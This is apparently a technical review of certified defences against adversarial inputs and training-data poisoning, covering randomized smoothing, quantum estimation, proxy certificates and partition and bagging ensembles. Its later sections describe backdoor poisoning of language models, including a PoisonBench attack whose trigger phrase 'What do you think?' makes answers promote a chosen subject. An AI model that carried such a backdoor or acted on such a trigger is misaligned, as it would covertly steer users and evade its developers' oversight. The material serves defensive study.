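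The paper's certificate is not valid as stated, because Giri and colleagues compute the radius with Cohen and colleagues' formula, which requires independent Gaussian noise on every feature. Here, a given feature keeps its exact value in $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$ of the copies. Suppose the base classifier outputs "malicious" only if one feature is zero or has exactly its original value. Its vote share is then 0.92, and with the paper's noise level of 0.3 the formula gives a radius of 0.42. If the attacker shifts this feature by 0.01, which is within that radius, the vote share drops to 0.20.

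A better formula would not make the certificate valid with this noise either. An attacker who changes a single feature changes 72% of the copies, which is enough to overturn even a unanimous vote in the worst case. The calculation for randomized ablation gives the same result for whole groups. If the noise shows 80% of the groups, a changed group is visible 80% of the time, and a majority certificate requires this chance to be below 50%. A valid version would have to hide more than half of the groups in every copy, or use knowledge of how the decision trees work.

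Even a valid radius would not show a defender whether a disguised program that still works can evade detection. The radius measures distance between lists of features, and the paper gives no limit on how far a working rewrite can move a program's list. It reports that most rewritten programs had a cosine similarity of over 99% with the originals, but cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists, not the distance. Two lists of Euclidean length 100 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are about 14 apart, while a unanimous vote of 50 copies gives a radius below 0.3. The paper therefore does not prove its claim that no rewriting by PyMetaEngine can change a file's label.

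## Reducing the number of model evaluations

Computing a smoothing certificate involves calculating the vote share that a given radius requires and estimating the actual vote share. Bojchevski and colleagues cut the calculation to milliseconds. Almost all the time now goes into the estimate, because each vote requires a run of the model or, against poisoning, often a whole training run. *RRISE* (2026) cites about 110 seconds per image on one graphics card for the Gaussian method of Cohen and colleagues.

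### How many votes a radius takes

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* gives the usual settings as 100,000 samples and an error probability of $\alpha = 0.001$. Since the lower bound from a unanimous vote is $\alpha^{1/n}$, establishing a required share $t$ takes at least

$$n = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln t}$$

samples, rounded up. For binary inputs whose bits flip with probability 0.2, the thresholds from the method of Lee and colleagues give these minimum counts:

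| Changed bits | Vote share required | Unanimous votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 52 |
| 2 | 0.96875 | 218 |
| 3 | 0.9921875 | 881 |
| 4 | 0.99275 | 950 |
| 5 | 0.99699 | 2,290 |

The number of model evaluations is roughly 6.9 divided by the distance between the threshold and 1. From one changed bit to three, each additional bit divides that distance by four and so quadruples the number of evaluations.

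Real votes are rarely unanimous, and a single dissenting vote raises the first sample count from 52 to 70. If the true vote share is 0.90, it typically takes about 1,600 samples to distinguish it from the threshold of 0.875. The uncertainty of an estimate normally shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the number needed. The uncertainty shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples only when the vote is nearly unanimous.

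Drawing a fixed number of samples wastes many of them on easy inputs. Ten votes may be enough to show that an input cannot be certified, and the other 99,990 then add nothing. If 100,000 votes turn out to be too few, the defender can't draw more and test again, because the first test has already used up the permitted error probability. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems* solves this with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with probability $1-\alpha$, so sampling can stop at any time. One version updates the bound after 2, 4, 8, 16 samples and so on, and allots $\alpha/(k(k+1))$ of the error probability to the update at sample $2^k$, which adds up to $\alpha$ over all updates. With unanimous votes, a one-sided bound of this kind passes 0.875 after 128 samples, compared with 52 when the number is fixed in advance, but this difference is small next to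 100,000.

### Amplitude estimation on a quantum computer

*Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing* (Wollschläger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to avoid the square-root scaling. A register of $d$ quantum bits, or qubits, can hold all $2^d$ binary strings in superposition, each with a number called an amplitude. Measuring the register returns one string, with probability equal to the square of its amplitude. Rotating each qubit by an angle that depends on the input bit and its flip probability gives every noisy copy $z$ the amplitude $\sqrt{\Pr[\phi(x) = z]}$.

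Measuring at this point would just produce one ordinary noisy copy. Instead, the algorithm groups the copies by whether the classifier gives them the label $y$. The superposition then behaves like an arrow in a plane, at an angle $\theta$ from the direction that stands for all the other copies, with

$$\sin^2\theta = p_y(x).$$

One call to the classifier, applied to the whole superposition, reverses the sign of every copy labelled $y$. Reflecting the result about the original arrow then completes a rotation by $2\theta$. The vote share determines $\theta$, so a share of 0.75, for example, gives a $\theta$ of 60 degrees and a rotation of 120 degrees. Phase estimation, a standard quantum routine, can measure $\theta$, and therefore the vote share, by applying the rotation repeatedly.

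With $t$ extra "counting" qubits, one run makes $T = 2^t$ calls to the classifier. Its estimate $\tilde{p}$ satisfies

$$|\tilde{p} - p| \le \frac{2\pi\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{T} + \frac{\pi^2}{T^2}$$

with probability at least $8/\pi^2$, about 0.81. To reach a failure probability of $\delta$, the algorithm repeats the run $\lceil 17\ln(1/\delta)\rceil$ times and takes the median. Halving the error doubles the number of calls instead of quadrupling it, which is the quadratic saving.

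The saving is asymptotic, and at moderate thresholds the repeats cancel it. A run can return only the values $\sin^2(\pi j/T)$ for whole numbers $j$, and the certificate uses the next lower value as its bound, so a vote share of exactly 1 gives a bound of $\cos^2(\pi/T)$. Certifying three flips in the table above requires $T = 64$, and $\delta = 0.001$ requires 118 repeats, which makes 7,552 calls compared with 881 ordinary samples. The formula for the repeats is cautious, but even the 21 repeats given by an exact calculation make 1,344 calls. The quantum method does save calls at extreme thresholds. Under the noise that Bojchevski and colleagues used for citations, certifying one added edge in Cora-ML requires a share of 0.999983, which takes about 414,000 unanimous samples but only about 121,000 quantum calls, even with the cautious number of repeats.

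### What was simulated

Wollschläger and colleagues ran everything as a simulation on an ordinary computer. They tested three tasks:

| Task | What the attacker may change | Possible variants per input |
|---|---|---|
| Is a handwritten digit a 4? | 17 pixels in a fixed window of a 16 × 16 image | 131,072 |
| Does a graph contain four mutually linked nodes? | The 15 possible edges among six nodes | 32,768 |
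| Is a film review positive? | Removal of 8 to 10 neutral words | 256 to 1,024 |

These inputs are small enough that the paper can compute the exact vote share by trying every variant, and it uses this value as its reference. For the reviews, two runs with nine counting qubits already take as many calls as trying all 1,024 variants.

In the simulations, the number of ordinary samples needed to match the accuracy of $N$ quantum calls grew as $N^{1.92}$ on the digits and $N^{1.78}$ on the graphs, which supports the predicted rate of $N^2$. But on the digits, the quantum error was still larger than the error from ordinary sampling over the range tested, so the advantage there is an extrapolation. With seven counting qubits, the share of digits certified came close to the exact share.

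The graph test also shows how the number of counting qubits limits the certified radius. The noise added each missing edge with probability 0.3 and deleted no edges. Certifying a graph against seven added edges then requires a vote share of 0.99989, but with eight counting qubits the bound on that share cannot exceed 0.99985, so the certificates covered at most six added edges. The exact calculation certified some graphs against any number of added edges, because a group of four linked nodes stays linked whatever edges the attacker adds.

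For every simulation, Wollschläger and colleagues computed the classifier's answer for each variant beforehand and used these answers to build an operation that reverses the right signs. Computing them takes all the evaluations that the method is supposed to save. No simulation ran a neural network on quantum hardware or translated one into quantum operations. A real application would have to rebuild the network as a reversible circuit that acts on superpositions, and they assume that this circuit would run about as fast as the original network.

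The method also needs a qubit for each position that the noise can change. That is 2,879 qubits for a Cora-ML word vector and 3.9 million for the citation graph, not counting any for the network. The calls in a run must act one after another on the same quantum state without corrupting it, whereas ordinary samples can run in parallel. The method is best seen as a way to reduce the number of calls, since there is no evidence yet about its running time.

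### Replacing the vote with a calibrated score

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes a proxy certificate that needs fewer samples on existing hardware but gives a weaker guarantee. It runs the model once, on a single noisy copy of the input. If the model's score for the predicted label is above a threshold $\lambda$, the proxy classifies the prediction as robust.

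A high score on one noisy copy proves nothing by itself, so the method has to calibrate the threshold. It takes a few hundred unlabelled inputs from the same source as the future ones and runs the full smoothing certificate on each. An input that passes is robust, so approving it can't be a mistake. The method then makes one noisy copy of every input that failed and counts how many of these copies score above $\lambda$. If $m(\lambda)$ is that count among $n$ calibration inputs, it picks the lowest threshold for which

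$$\frac{1 + m(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \tau_r.$$

This is conformal risk control, a statistical technique for keeping an average error rate below a chosen level on new data.

The target $\tau_r$ is stricter than the error rate $\tau$ that the defender will tolerate, because an attacked input may pass the proxy more often than the clean one. The proxy's approval is itself a yes-or-no output computed under noise, so the likelihood-ratio argument limits this increase. The method sets $\tau_r$ so that an attack of size $r$ can raise the error rate to at most $\tau$. For images under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, a tolerance of $\tau = 5\%$ gives a target of $\tau_r = 1.6\%$ at a Euclidean radius of 0.25. With 500 calibration inputs, at most seven uncertified ones may then pass the proxy.

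The main savings come from ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.14. The baseline used 2,000 model runs per photograph, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 for the certificate:

| Method | Runs for the certificate | Runs in total | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing certificate | 1,950 | 2,000 | 70.06% |
| Proxy alone | 1 | 51 | 56.11% |
| Proxy, then full certificate if it rejects | 779 | 829 | 72.35% |

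The advertised 1,950-fold reduction in runs doesn't count the runs that choose the label. Including them, the proxy alone reduces the number of runs 39-fold, and the combination reduces it 2.4-fold. At a radius of 0.5, the combination saves only a quarter of the runs, because the proxy rejects three in four photographs. A version with heavier calibration accepts more photographs at large radii, but needs 20,000 runs for each calibration input.

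Early stopping could provide part of this saving without weakening the guarantee. At a radius of 0.14, a photograph needs a vote share of only 0.61. Thirty samples with at most three dissenting votes are enough to establish this share with an error probability below 0.0005. In the paper's results, 45.5% of the photographs had certificates at a radius of 0.75, which requires a share of at least 0.933. Most of those would pass the 30-sample test. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that early stopping can be combined with their method, but leave it to future work.

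### A guarantee on average

An ordinary smoothing certificate holds for each input separately. The proxy's guarantee is marginal: on average over future inputs, calibration sets and noise, at most a fraction $\tau$ of all inputs will be approved even though an attack has changed their label. Adding the full certificate as a second step does not restore the stronger guarantee, because the proxy's mistakes remain. In the table above, the combination approves 2.29 percentage points more inputs than the full certificate alone, which would have refused these additional inputs.

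The tolerance is a share of all inputs, so the share among approved inputs can be higher. On CIFAR10 at a radius of 0.12, 2.8% of the images were approved without a full certificate, and these made up about 6% of all approvals. The proxy approved only 23% of cat pictures, and 12% of those approvals lacked a full certificate. Not all of these predictions are vulnerable, because the full certificate also rejects some robust inputs. When Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked the images, the measured error stayed below 5% on average.

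The average is also valid only if the attacker does not choose the clean inputs. The attacker may know the model and alter any input within the radius, but the clean inputs must come from the same distribution as the calibration set. A malware author who picks, from many programs, the one that the proxy handles worst breaks this assumption. The uses that the paper suggests, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs should get the more compute-intensive certificate, are less sensitive to it.

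### The one test on discrete data

All the savings above were measured on images with Gaussian noise. The only discrete data in the paper is AG-News, a collection of news articles in four topics. The full certificate there is CERT-ED, which deletes words at a fixed rate, with RoBERTa as the base classifier. The shares of articles correctly classified and approved were:

| Changed tokens | Full certificate | Proxy |
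|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7% | 66.3% |
| 2 | 75.2% | 43.6% |
| 3 | 60.3% | 23.5% |
| 4 | 38.2% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 4.5% |

The paper gives no count of model runs for this test. The same error budget also allows a larger share of approvals to be false when approvals are rare. At five tokens, the proxy approved only 4.5% of all articles, and the reported rate of false approvals was 3.3% of all articles, so the full certificate would have refused nearly three quarters of the articles the proxy approved.

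The paper says the proxy's guarantee covers an attacker who inserts tokens, but its formula is valid only for one who deletes them. The formula assumes that $r$ changes can multiply the approval rate by at most $1/p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, so a rate of zero would stay at zero. Suppose the noise deletes 90% of the tokens, and the attacker inserts a word that makes the model very confident of a wrong label. That word survives in 10% of the noisy copies, and the proxy may approve all of them even if it approved no copy of the clean article. The error rate could then be 10%, twice the 5% tolerance. With a correct bound for insertions, no threshold could meet that tolerance at this deletion rate unless nearly half of the articles had full certificates or the proxy rejected everything.

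## Splitting or resampling the training set: guarantees against poisoning

Smoothing against poisoning takes a lot of computation because it trains every model on a noisy copy of the whole training set. Training each model on a small piece of the data takes less. A poisoned example can then influence only the models whose pieces contain it, and the other models can outvote them. This argument doesn't depend on what the examples contain, so it works equally well for emails, program files and photographs. The size of an attack is the number of training examples the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces.

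### One model for each part

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into $k$ non-overlapping parts, trains one model on each part, and returns the label with the most votes. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns data into a number, assigns each example to a part. For images, the part number is the remainder when the sum of all pixel values is divided by $k$.

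The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the defender instead assigned examples to the parts in rotation, an attacker could insert one example at the start and move every later example to a different part. Training must also be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. A model then changes only if its own part changes.

Inserting or deleting one example therefore affects one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the gap between them by two. If the leader has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the certified radius is

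$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 50 models classify an email, with 31 votes for "spam", 12 for "newsletter" and 7 split among other labels. The gap is 19, so the radius is 9. Nine changes can bring the vote to 22 against 21, and a tenth can reverse it. The defender has counted every vote, so the certificate is deterministic.

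Replacing an example is equivalent to deleting it and inserting a new one. The new version may have a different hash value and fall in another part, so one replacement can affect two models and change two votes. The radius of 9 therefore covers only four replacements. Relabelling is an exception if the hash does not depend on the label, as is the case for these images. The example then stays in its part, and relabelling it can change only one vote.

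The proof assumes that a single poisoned example can change the vote of the model trained on it to any label, which is pessimistic for most models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) avoids this assumption for attacks that change labels by using knowledge of the ensemble's networks.

### The price of small parts

The radius cannot exceed $k/2$, so large radii require many parts, each with few examples. Levine and Feizi tested this trade-off on MNIST, CIFAR10 and a 43-class set of German traffic signs. The median radius in the table is the number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%. The last column is the reported training time per part multiplied by the number of parts.

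| Dataset | Parts | Examples per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius | Training on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – | 5.0 hours |
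| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

On MNIST, a model trained on twenty images, about two per digit, is wrong half of the time. But the wrong votes are spread over nine other digits, so the correct digit usually still leads by a wide margin. CIFAR10 is much harder to learn from a few examples. Increasing the number of parts from 50 to 250 raised the largest possible radius from 25 to 125, but the median radius fell from 9 to 5 because far fewer models voted for the correct label. With 1,000 parts, accuracy was below 50% even without an attack.

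The best number of parts also depends on the size of the attack. In a later run of the same method on CIFAR10, certified accuracy at 20 changes was 34.0% with 250 parts and 19.4% with 50. At 10 changes, 50 parts did slightly better.

This trade-off may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction requires at least $m$ clean examples, a training set of $n$ examples can tolerate only about $n/m$ poisoned ones. A partition ensemble can split the set into about $n/m$ parts of that size and tolerate up to half that many changes. If the conjecture is true and the base models learn from as few examples as any method can, splitting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Further progress would then have to come mostly from models that learn from less data.

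### Two refinements of the vote

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) improves the bound by using each example to train several models. The method splits the data into $kd$ small parts and trains $kd$ models, each on $d$ of the parts. Each model is still trained on $1/k$ of the data, and each example is used to train $d$ models.

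For $k = 50$ and $d = 16$, there are 800 models, and a poisoned example can affect 16 of them. If all 16 voted for the leader, the gap could fall by 32 votes, the same fraction of the total as before. But suppose nine voted for the leader, four for the runner-up and three for other labels. Each of the nine can reduce the gap by two and each of the three by one, while the four cannot reduce it, so the gap falls by at most 21. For an attack with $r$ changes, the certificate adds up the $r$ largest such reductions.

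The gains are small for the amount of extra training. With $d = 32$, certified accuracy on CIFAR10 against ten changes to the training set rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. The largest improvements were 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR10 and 4.77 on traffic signs, and each took 32 times as much training. Accuracy without an attack stayed about the same.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) gets a similar improvement without training more models. In the email example, seven models chose neither "spam" nor "newsletter", so in the plain vote they don't affect the margin between those two labels. A run-off counts all 50 models, each as a vote for whichever of the two labels it scores higher. If six of the seven score "spam" higher, the result is 37 to 13, and reversing it takes at least 12 changes instead of 10.

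The run-off also gives the attacker two new ways to change the prediction. The attacker can raise two other labels above "spam" in the first round, so that "spam" never reaches the run-off, or can replace "newsletter" in the run-off with a label that does better against "spam". The certificate uses the smallest of the lower bounds on the number of changes each route requires.

Run-offs improved the certified accuracy of Deep Partition Aggregation by up to 4.73 points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR10 and 3.18 on traffic signs. Accuracy without an attack fell slightly because the second round includes models that classify the input poorly. For large attacks, the method sometimes did better than Finite Aggregation with far less computation. Training the models for 250 parts of CIFAR10 took about 3 hours, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with $d = 16$.

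The paper's largest reported gain, nearly 28 points over Finite Aggregation on CIFAR10, is harder to trust. It comes from training 32 networks on each part with different random seeds and averaging their scores. Certified accuracy at 20 changes was 27.5% with 16 networks per part and 47.6% with 32, but on traffic signs the same doubling added less than half a point. The two CIFAR10 runs probably differed in some other way too. The run-off itself contributed at most 3.7 points on CIFAR10.

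### Random subsamples

Bagging trains many models on random subsamples of the training set and takes a majority vote. Statisticians originally introduced it to improve accuracy, and they generally use large subsamples, often half of the data. Subsamples of that size are too large for a useful certificate, because a single poisoned example would be in the training data of about half of the models. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) uses very small subsamples and proves how many poisoned examples the vote can tolerate.

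Let the training set have $n$ examples, and let each model train on $s$ examples drawn at random with replacement, so the same example may appear twice. If an attacker modifies $r$ examples, a single draw avoids them with probability $1 - r/n$, and the whole subsample avoids them with probability

$$q = \left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)^{s}.$$

As with hidden words, only the subsamples that contain a modified example can change their votes, and they make up a fraction $1-q$ of the total. In the worst case, the leader's vote share $p_1$ falls by $1-q$ and the runner-up's share $p_2$ rises by the same amount. The label is therefore safe if

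$$p_1 - p_2 > 2(1-q), \qquad\text{or}\qquad r < n\left(1 - \Big(1 - \frac{p_1-p_2}{2}\Big)^{1/s}\right).$$

For MNIST, with $n = 60{,}000$, $s = 100$ and a vote-share gap of 0.9, the limit is

$$60{,}000 \times (1 - 0.55^{0.01}) = 357.6,$$

so the certificate covers 357 modified examples. At that point, about 55% of the subsamples are still clean.

The same gap certifies up to 386 insertions if the attacker can only insert examples, and up to 1,365 deletions if the attacker can only delete them. The deletion limit is higher because deleting examples removes some of the subsamples that supported the leader but cannot create new votes for the runner-up. Jia and colleagues prove that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about the base learning algorithm.

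Jia and colleagues estimate the vote shares for all 10,000 test images from the same 1,000 models, using Clopper-Pearson bounds. They divide an error probability of 0.001 among the images and labels, so the chance that even one certificate is false is at most 0.1%. This requirement is strict enough that a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of 0.982 on the winning label's share. With $s = 100$ on MNIST, a prediction can then be certified against at most 393 modified training examples, compared with 414 if the defender knew the exact shares.

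With these settings, certified accuracy on MNIST was 91.1% when the attacker could insert, delete or modify any 100 examples. On the easier task of distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, bagging with subsamples of 50 reached 96.95% at 50 poisoned examples, while three earlier certified methods scored zero. Part of this difference arises because two of the earlier methods count changes to individual pixel values and labels, so replacing one image counts as 785 changes.

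Larger subsamples again made the vote more accurate without an attack but less robust to large attacks. In most experiments, Jia and colleagues used subsamples of 30 examples for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR10. They also gave the CIFAR10 models features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. With these features, subsamples of only 100 images were enough, and certified accuracy improved considerably. The certificate then holds only if nobody poisoned the pretraining data.

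### Deterministic parts or random subsamples?

Guarantees from splitting have no error probability, whereas those from bagging can be wrong because they rely on estimated vote shares. Wang and colleagues point out that a running service keeps receiving new inputs, so its total error probability keeps growing. A defender could limit the total by allowing a smaller error probability for each new input, which lowers the bounds only slightly. But this works only if nobody chooses inputs after seeing how the models vote.

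If the vote shares are known, random subsamples give the stronger bound. With disjoint parts, each poisoned example can affect a different model, whereas some random subsamples contain several poisoned examples and others none. Levine and Feizi calculate that if 200 of 60,000 labels are changed and each model uses 50 labels, the attack can affect 16.7% of the models with disjoint parts and 15.4% with random subsamples. The difference grows as more examples are poisoned. For 600 disjoint parts of 100 images and the same gap of 0.9, the certificate covers about 270 insertions, compared with 386 for bagging.

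On CIFAR10, splitting looks better than random selection against inserted examples, which Wang and colleagues consider the most realistic attack, but the published results do not settle which method is better against replacements. They report that Deep Partition Aggregation certified more than 46% of the images against ten poisoned examples and about 34% against twenty, while random selection certified less than 40% and 25%. The two figures for splitting come from different ensembles, one with 50 parts and one with 250. The certificates for splitting count insertions and deletions, while those for random selection also cover replacements, and ten replacements can count as twenty changes for a partition ensemble.

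Splitting also takes less computation to train, because each example goes to only one model. With 1,000 subsamples of 500 images, bagging on CIFAR10 processes ten times as many examples as the training set contains. But bagging lets the defender choose the number of models and the size of their training sets separately, whereas adding parts to a partition ensemble leaves less data for each model. Bagging also doesn't require a deterministic learning algorithm.

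Both certificates hold for any fixed test input, including one with a backdoor trigger. They prove that the models would have given the triggered input the same label without the poisoning. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore counts backdoors as covered, assuming the trigger has no effect unless the attacker has also poisoned the training data. Other methods drop this assumption by adding noise to the subsamples and the test input, or by splitting the features instead of the examples.

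### From one label to a whole text

Language models generate text one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extend partition ensembles to this setting in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They fine-tune a separate copy of a pretrained language model on each part of the training data. At every position in the answer, the models vote on the next token, and the winning token is added to the context for the next vote.

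The radius from the vote on each token holds only if all earlier tokens stay the same, because changing one alters the context for every later vote. The certified radius for a sequence is therefore the smallest radius among its tokens. For example, if the first four tokens have radii of 9, 6, 7 and 3, six changes to the training data cannot alter the first three tokens, but the radius for all four is only 3.

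A second difference is that many changes to a text are harmless. An answer that starts with "To" instead of "You" may give the same advice. Ghitu and Wicker call a guarantee against any change stability, and a guarantee against particular harmful outputs validity. Validity can hold against much larger attacks. Suppose 20 models cast nine votes for one token, six for another, three for a third and two for a harmful one. Two changes can replace the leader with the runner-up, so the stability radius is 1. For the harmful token to win, it must overtake both leading tokens. It takes four changes to bring it level at six votes, so the validity radius is 3.

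The paper's formula for this calculation is wrong when the harmful token already has votes. It returns the total number of votes the harmful token needs to catch up, without subtracting the votes it already has. If the ordinary token has ten votes and the harmful one has eight, two changes are enough to reverse the result, but the formula gives a radius of 9. If the experiments used this formula, their validity results are too high wherever some models already voted for the harmful token.

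Voting on every token is also slow, because each model has to wait for the others before it can continue. Ghitu and Wicker suggest letting each model write several tokens and then voting on whole phrases. This needs fewer rounds, but two models that word the same answer slightly differently no longer vote for the same phrase. In tests with five-token phrases, later phrases had larger radii than earlier ones. The models often ended in the same stock refusal, so part of this robustness comes from answers with little content.

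### Certified tool calls and chatbot answers

Ghitu and Wicker tested an assistant that chooses among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters on each part. They treated every other valid tool call as harmful. The median radius was 249 out of a maximum of 250, so half of the calls were safe against changes amounting to about 0.5% of the training set. The faulty formula should matter little here, because a radius this close to the maximum requires a nearly unanimous vote.

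The ensemble chose the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning, so many certified calls may still be wrong. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, and the certificate does not cover attacks on that model's original training data. Running the models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

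The other experiments use preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with a mark for the better one. Developers use such data to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful. Ghitu and Wicker split a public preference dataset from Anthropic, an AI company, into 20 parts and trained three small language models on them. The table gives the share of prompts for which the first token of the answer could not change:

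| Model | Vote | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Plain | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% |
| OLMo-1B | Run-off | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | Plain | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | Run-off | 100% | 90.6% | 42.4% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Plain | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Run-off | 100% | 94.8% | 53.9% |

The run-off helps much more here than on images, probably because the first-round votes are spread over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. But the guarantee covers only the beginning of an answer. The certified part averaged about six tokens with the plain vote and eight with the run-off against a single change, and at most 1.3 tokens against nine changes.

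The validity results look far better, but the stability results are a better guide to what the method can certify. For OLMo-1B at nine changes, the first token could not become the harmful one in 54.8% of cases, and in 99.0% when the certificate considered 100 prompts together. The joint certificate assumes that the attacker has to spend one budget on all of the prompts. But a model trained on a poisoned part can change its answers to every prompt at once, so considering the prompts together should help only modestly. For stability, doing so raised the OLMo-1B figure only from 45.5% to 46.3%. The optimization problem as printed also lets the attacker use only models that already vote for the harmful token, which is the reverse of what the proof describes.

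### A test against poisoned preferences

Ghitu and Wicker also tested the ensembles against an attack from PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark for data poisoning. The attack alters about 10% of the preference data so that the preferred answers mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or Starbucks. It is a backdoor attack because the model is meant to mention the subject only when a prompt ends with the words "What do you think?". Ghitu and Wicker measured how much more often the subject appeared than in answers from a model trained on clean data.

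The ensemble reduced this increase in all 24 comparisons, which covered three models, four subjects and two levels of randomness in the answers. For OLMo-1B with Tesla as the subject, the increase fell from 48.9 to 5.7 percentage points in the more random setting. For Qwen1.5-4B with immigration, it fell from 40.5 to 2.9 points. The ensemble had the smallest effect on Gemma2-2B, where the attack had mostly failed even against a single model.

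No certificate explains this success, because with 20 parts the radius is at most about ten changes, and an attack on 10% of the data poisons every part. One possible reason is that a vote on each token favours common words over an unusual name. Another is that the models in the ensemble had less training. To keep the total computation equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each of the 20 others for only 250, so the 20 models may have learned less of the backdoor because they learned less overall. Training a single model for 250 steps on the poisoned data would separate the effects of short training and voting, but the paper does not include that comparison.

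## Flipped training labels: random relabelling and exact certificates

Partition ensembles protect against attackers who insert or rewrite whole training examples. If the attacker can change only the labels, a proof can rely on the inputs being unchanged.

Rosenfeld and colleagues smooth over the $n$ training labels, flipping each with probability $q$, to certify predictions against an attacker who changes up to $r$ labels. To avoid a training run for every vote, they use a model that can be trained with a single formula.

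### A prediction that is a weighted sum of labels

A fixed function $h$, such as a network trained earlier on other data, turns each example into a list of features. Only the last step learns from the labels. It fits the labels 0 and 1 with a linear function of the features by least squares, and the prediction for a test input $x$ is then a weighted sum of the training labels:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i, \qquad w = X\,(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} h(x).$$

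The rows of $X$ are the features of the training examples, and $\lambda$ is a regularization constant that prevents extreme weights. The classifier returns label 1 if the sum is at least one half. The weights do not depend on the labels, so relabelling the data requires a new sum but no retraining.

Even the sampling turns out to be unnecessary. If the prediction is 1 and $\tilde{y}$ are the noisy labels, the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of independent random quantities, limits the share of votes for 0:

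$$\Pr\Big[\sum_i w_i \tilde{y}_i \le \tfrac12\Big] \le e^{t/2} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t w_i \tilde{y}_i}\big] \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

Each factor is simple. It is $(1-q)e^{-tw_i} + q$ for an example labelled 1 and $q\,e^{-tw_i} + (1-q)$ for one labelled 0. A computer quickly finds the $t$ that gives the smallest product, and subtracting this product from 1 gives a lower bound $p$ on the vote share, with no error probability. The prediction cannot change as long as

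$$r \le \frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

The formula compares the noise around the original labels with the noise around the attacked ones. Their Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is $r(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$. A prediction with vote share $p$ can tolerate a divergence of up to $-\tfrac12\ln(4p(1-p))$.

Suppose the training set consists of 100 emails with the same features as the test email, all labelled spam. Each weight is then almost exactly 1/100. With $q = 0.3$, the Chernoff bound puts the share of opposing votes below 0.00017, and the formula certifies 10 flips. The likelihood-ratio calculation of Lee and colleagues certifies 19 from the same vote share, which fits the paper's finding that it roughly doubles the radius but takes longer to compute. The attacker would actually have to flip more than 50 labels. Both certificates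 fall short of this because they must hold for any function of the labels, including one that relies on only a few of them and is much easier to attack than an average.

### Digits, photographs and film reviews

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the method on 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7. They also attacked an ordinary network, with fairly crude attacks, so the second column may overstate its robustness. The other columns give certified accuracy:

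| Flipped labels | Ordinary network under attack | $q = 0.3$ | $q = 0.45$ | $q = 0.475$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 94.0% | 78.6% | 72.9% |
| 100 | 91.6% | 89.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| 500 | 46.7% | 74.7% | 70.0% | 68.7% |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 57.3% | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.7% | 40.9% | 59.5% | 63.8% |

More noise raises accuracy against large attacks but lowers it against small ones. A classifier that always answers "1" would score about 50% in every row, so the 40.9% in the bottom row is useless. Attacks on the smoothed classifier itself left its accuracy less than ten percentage points above the certified figure.

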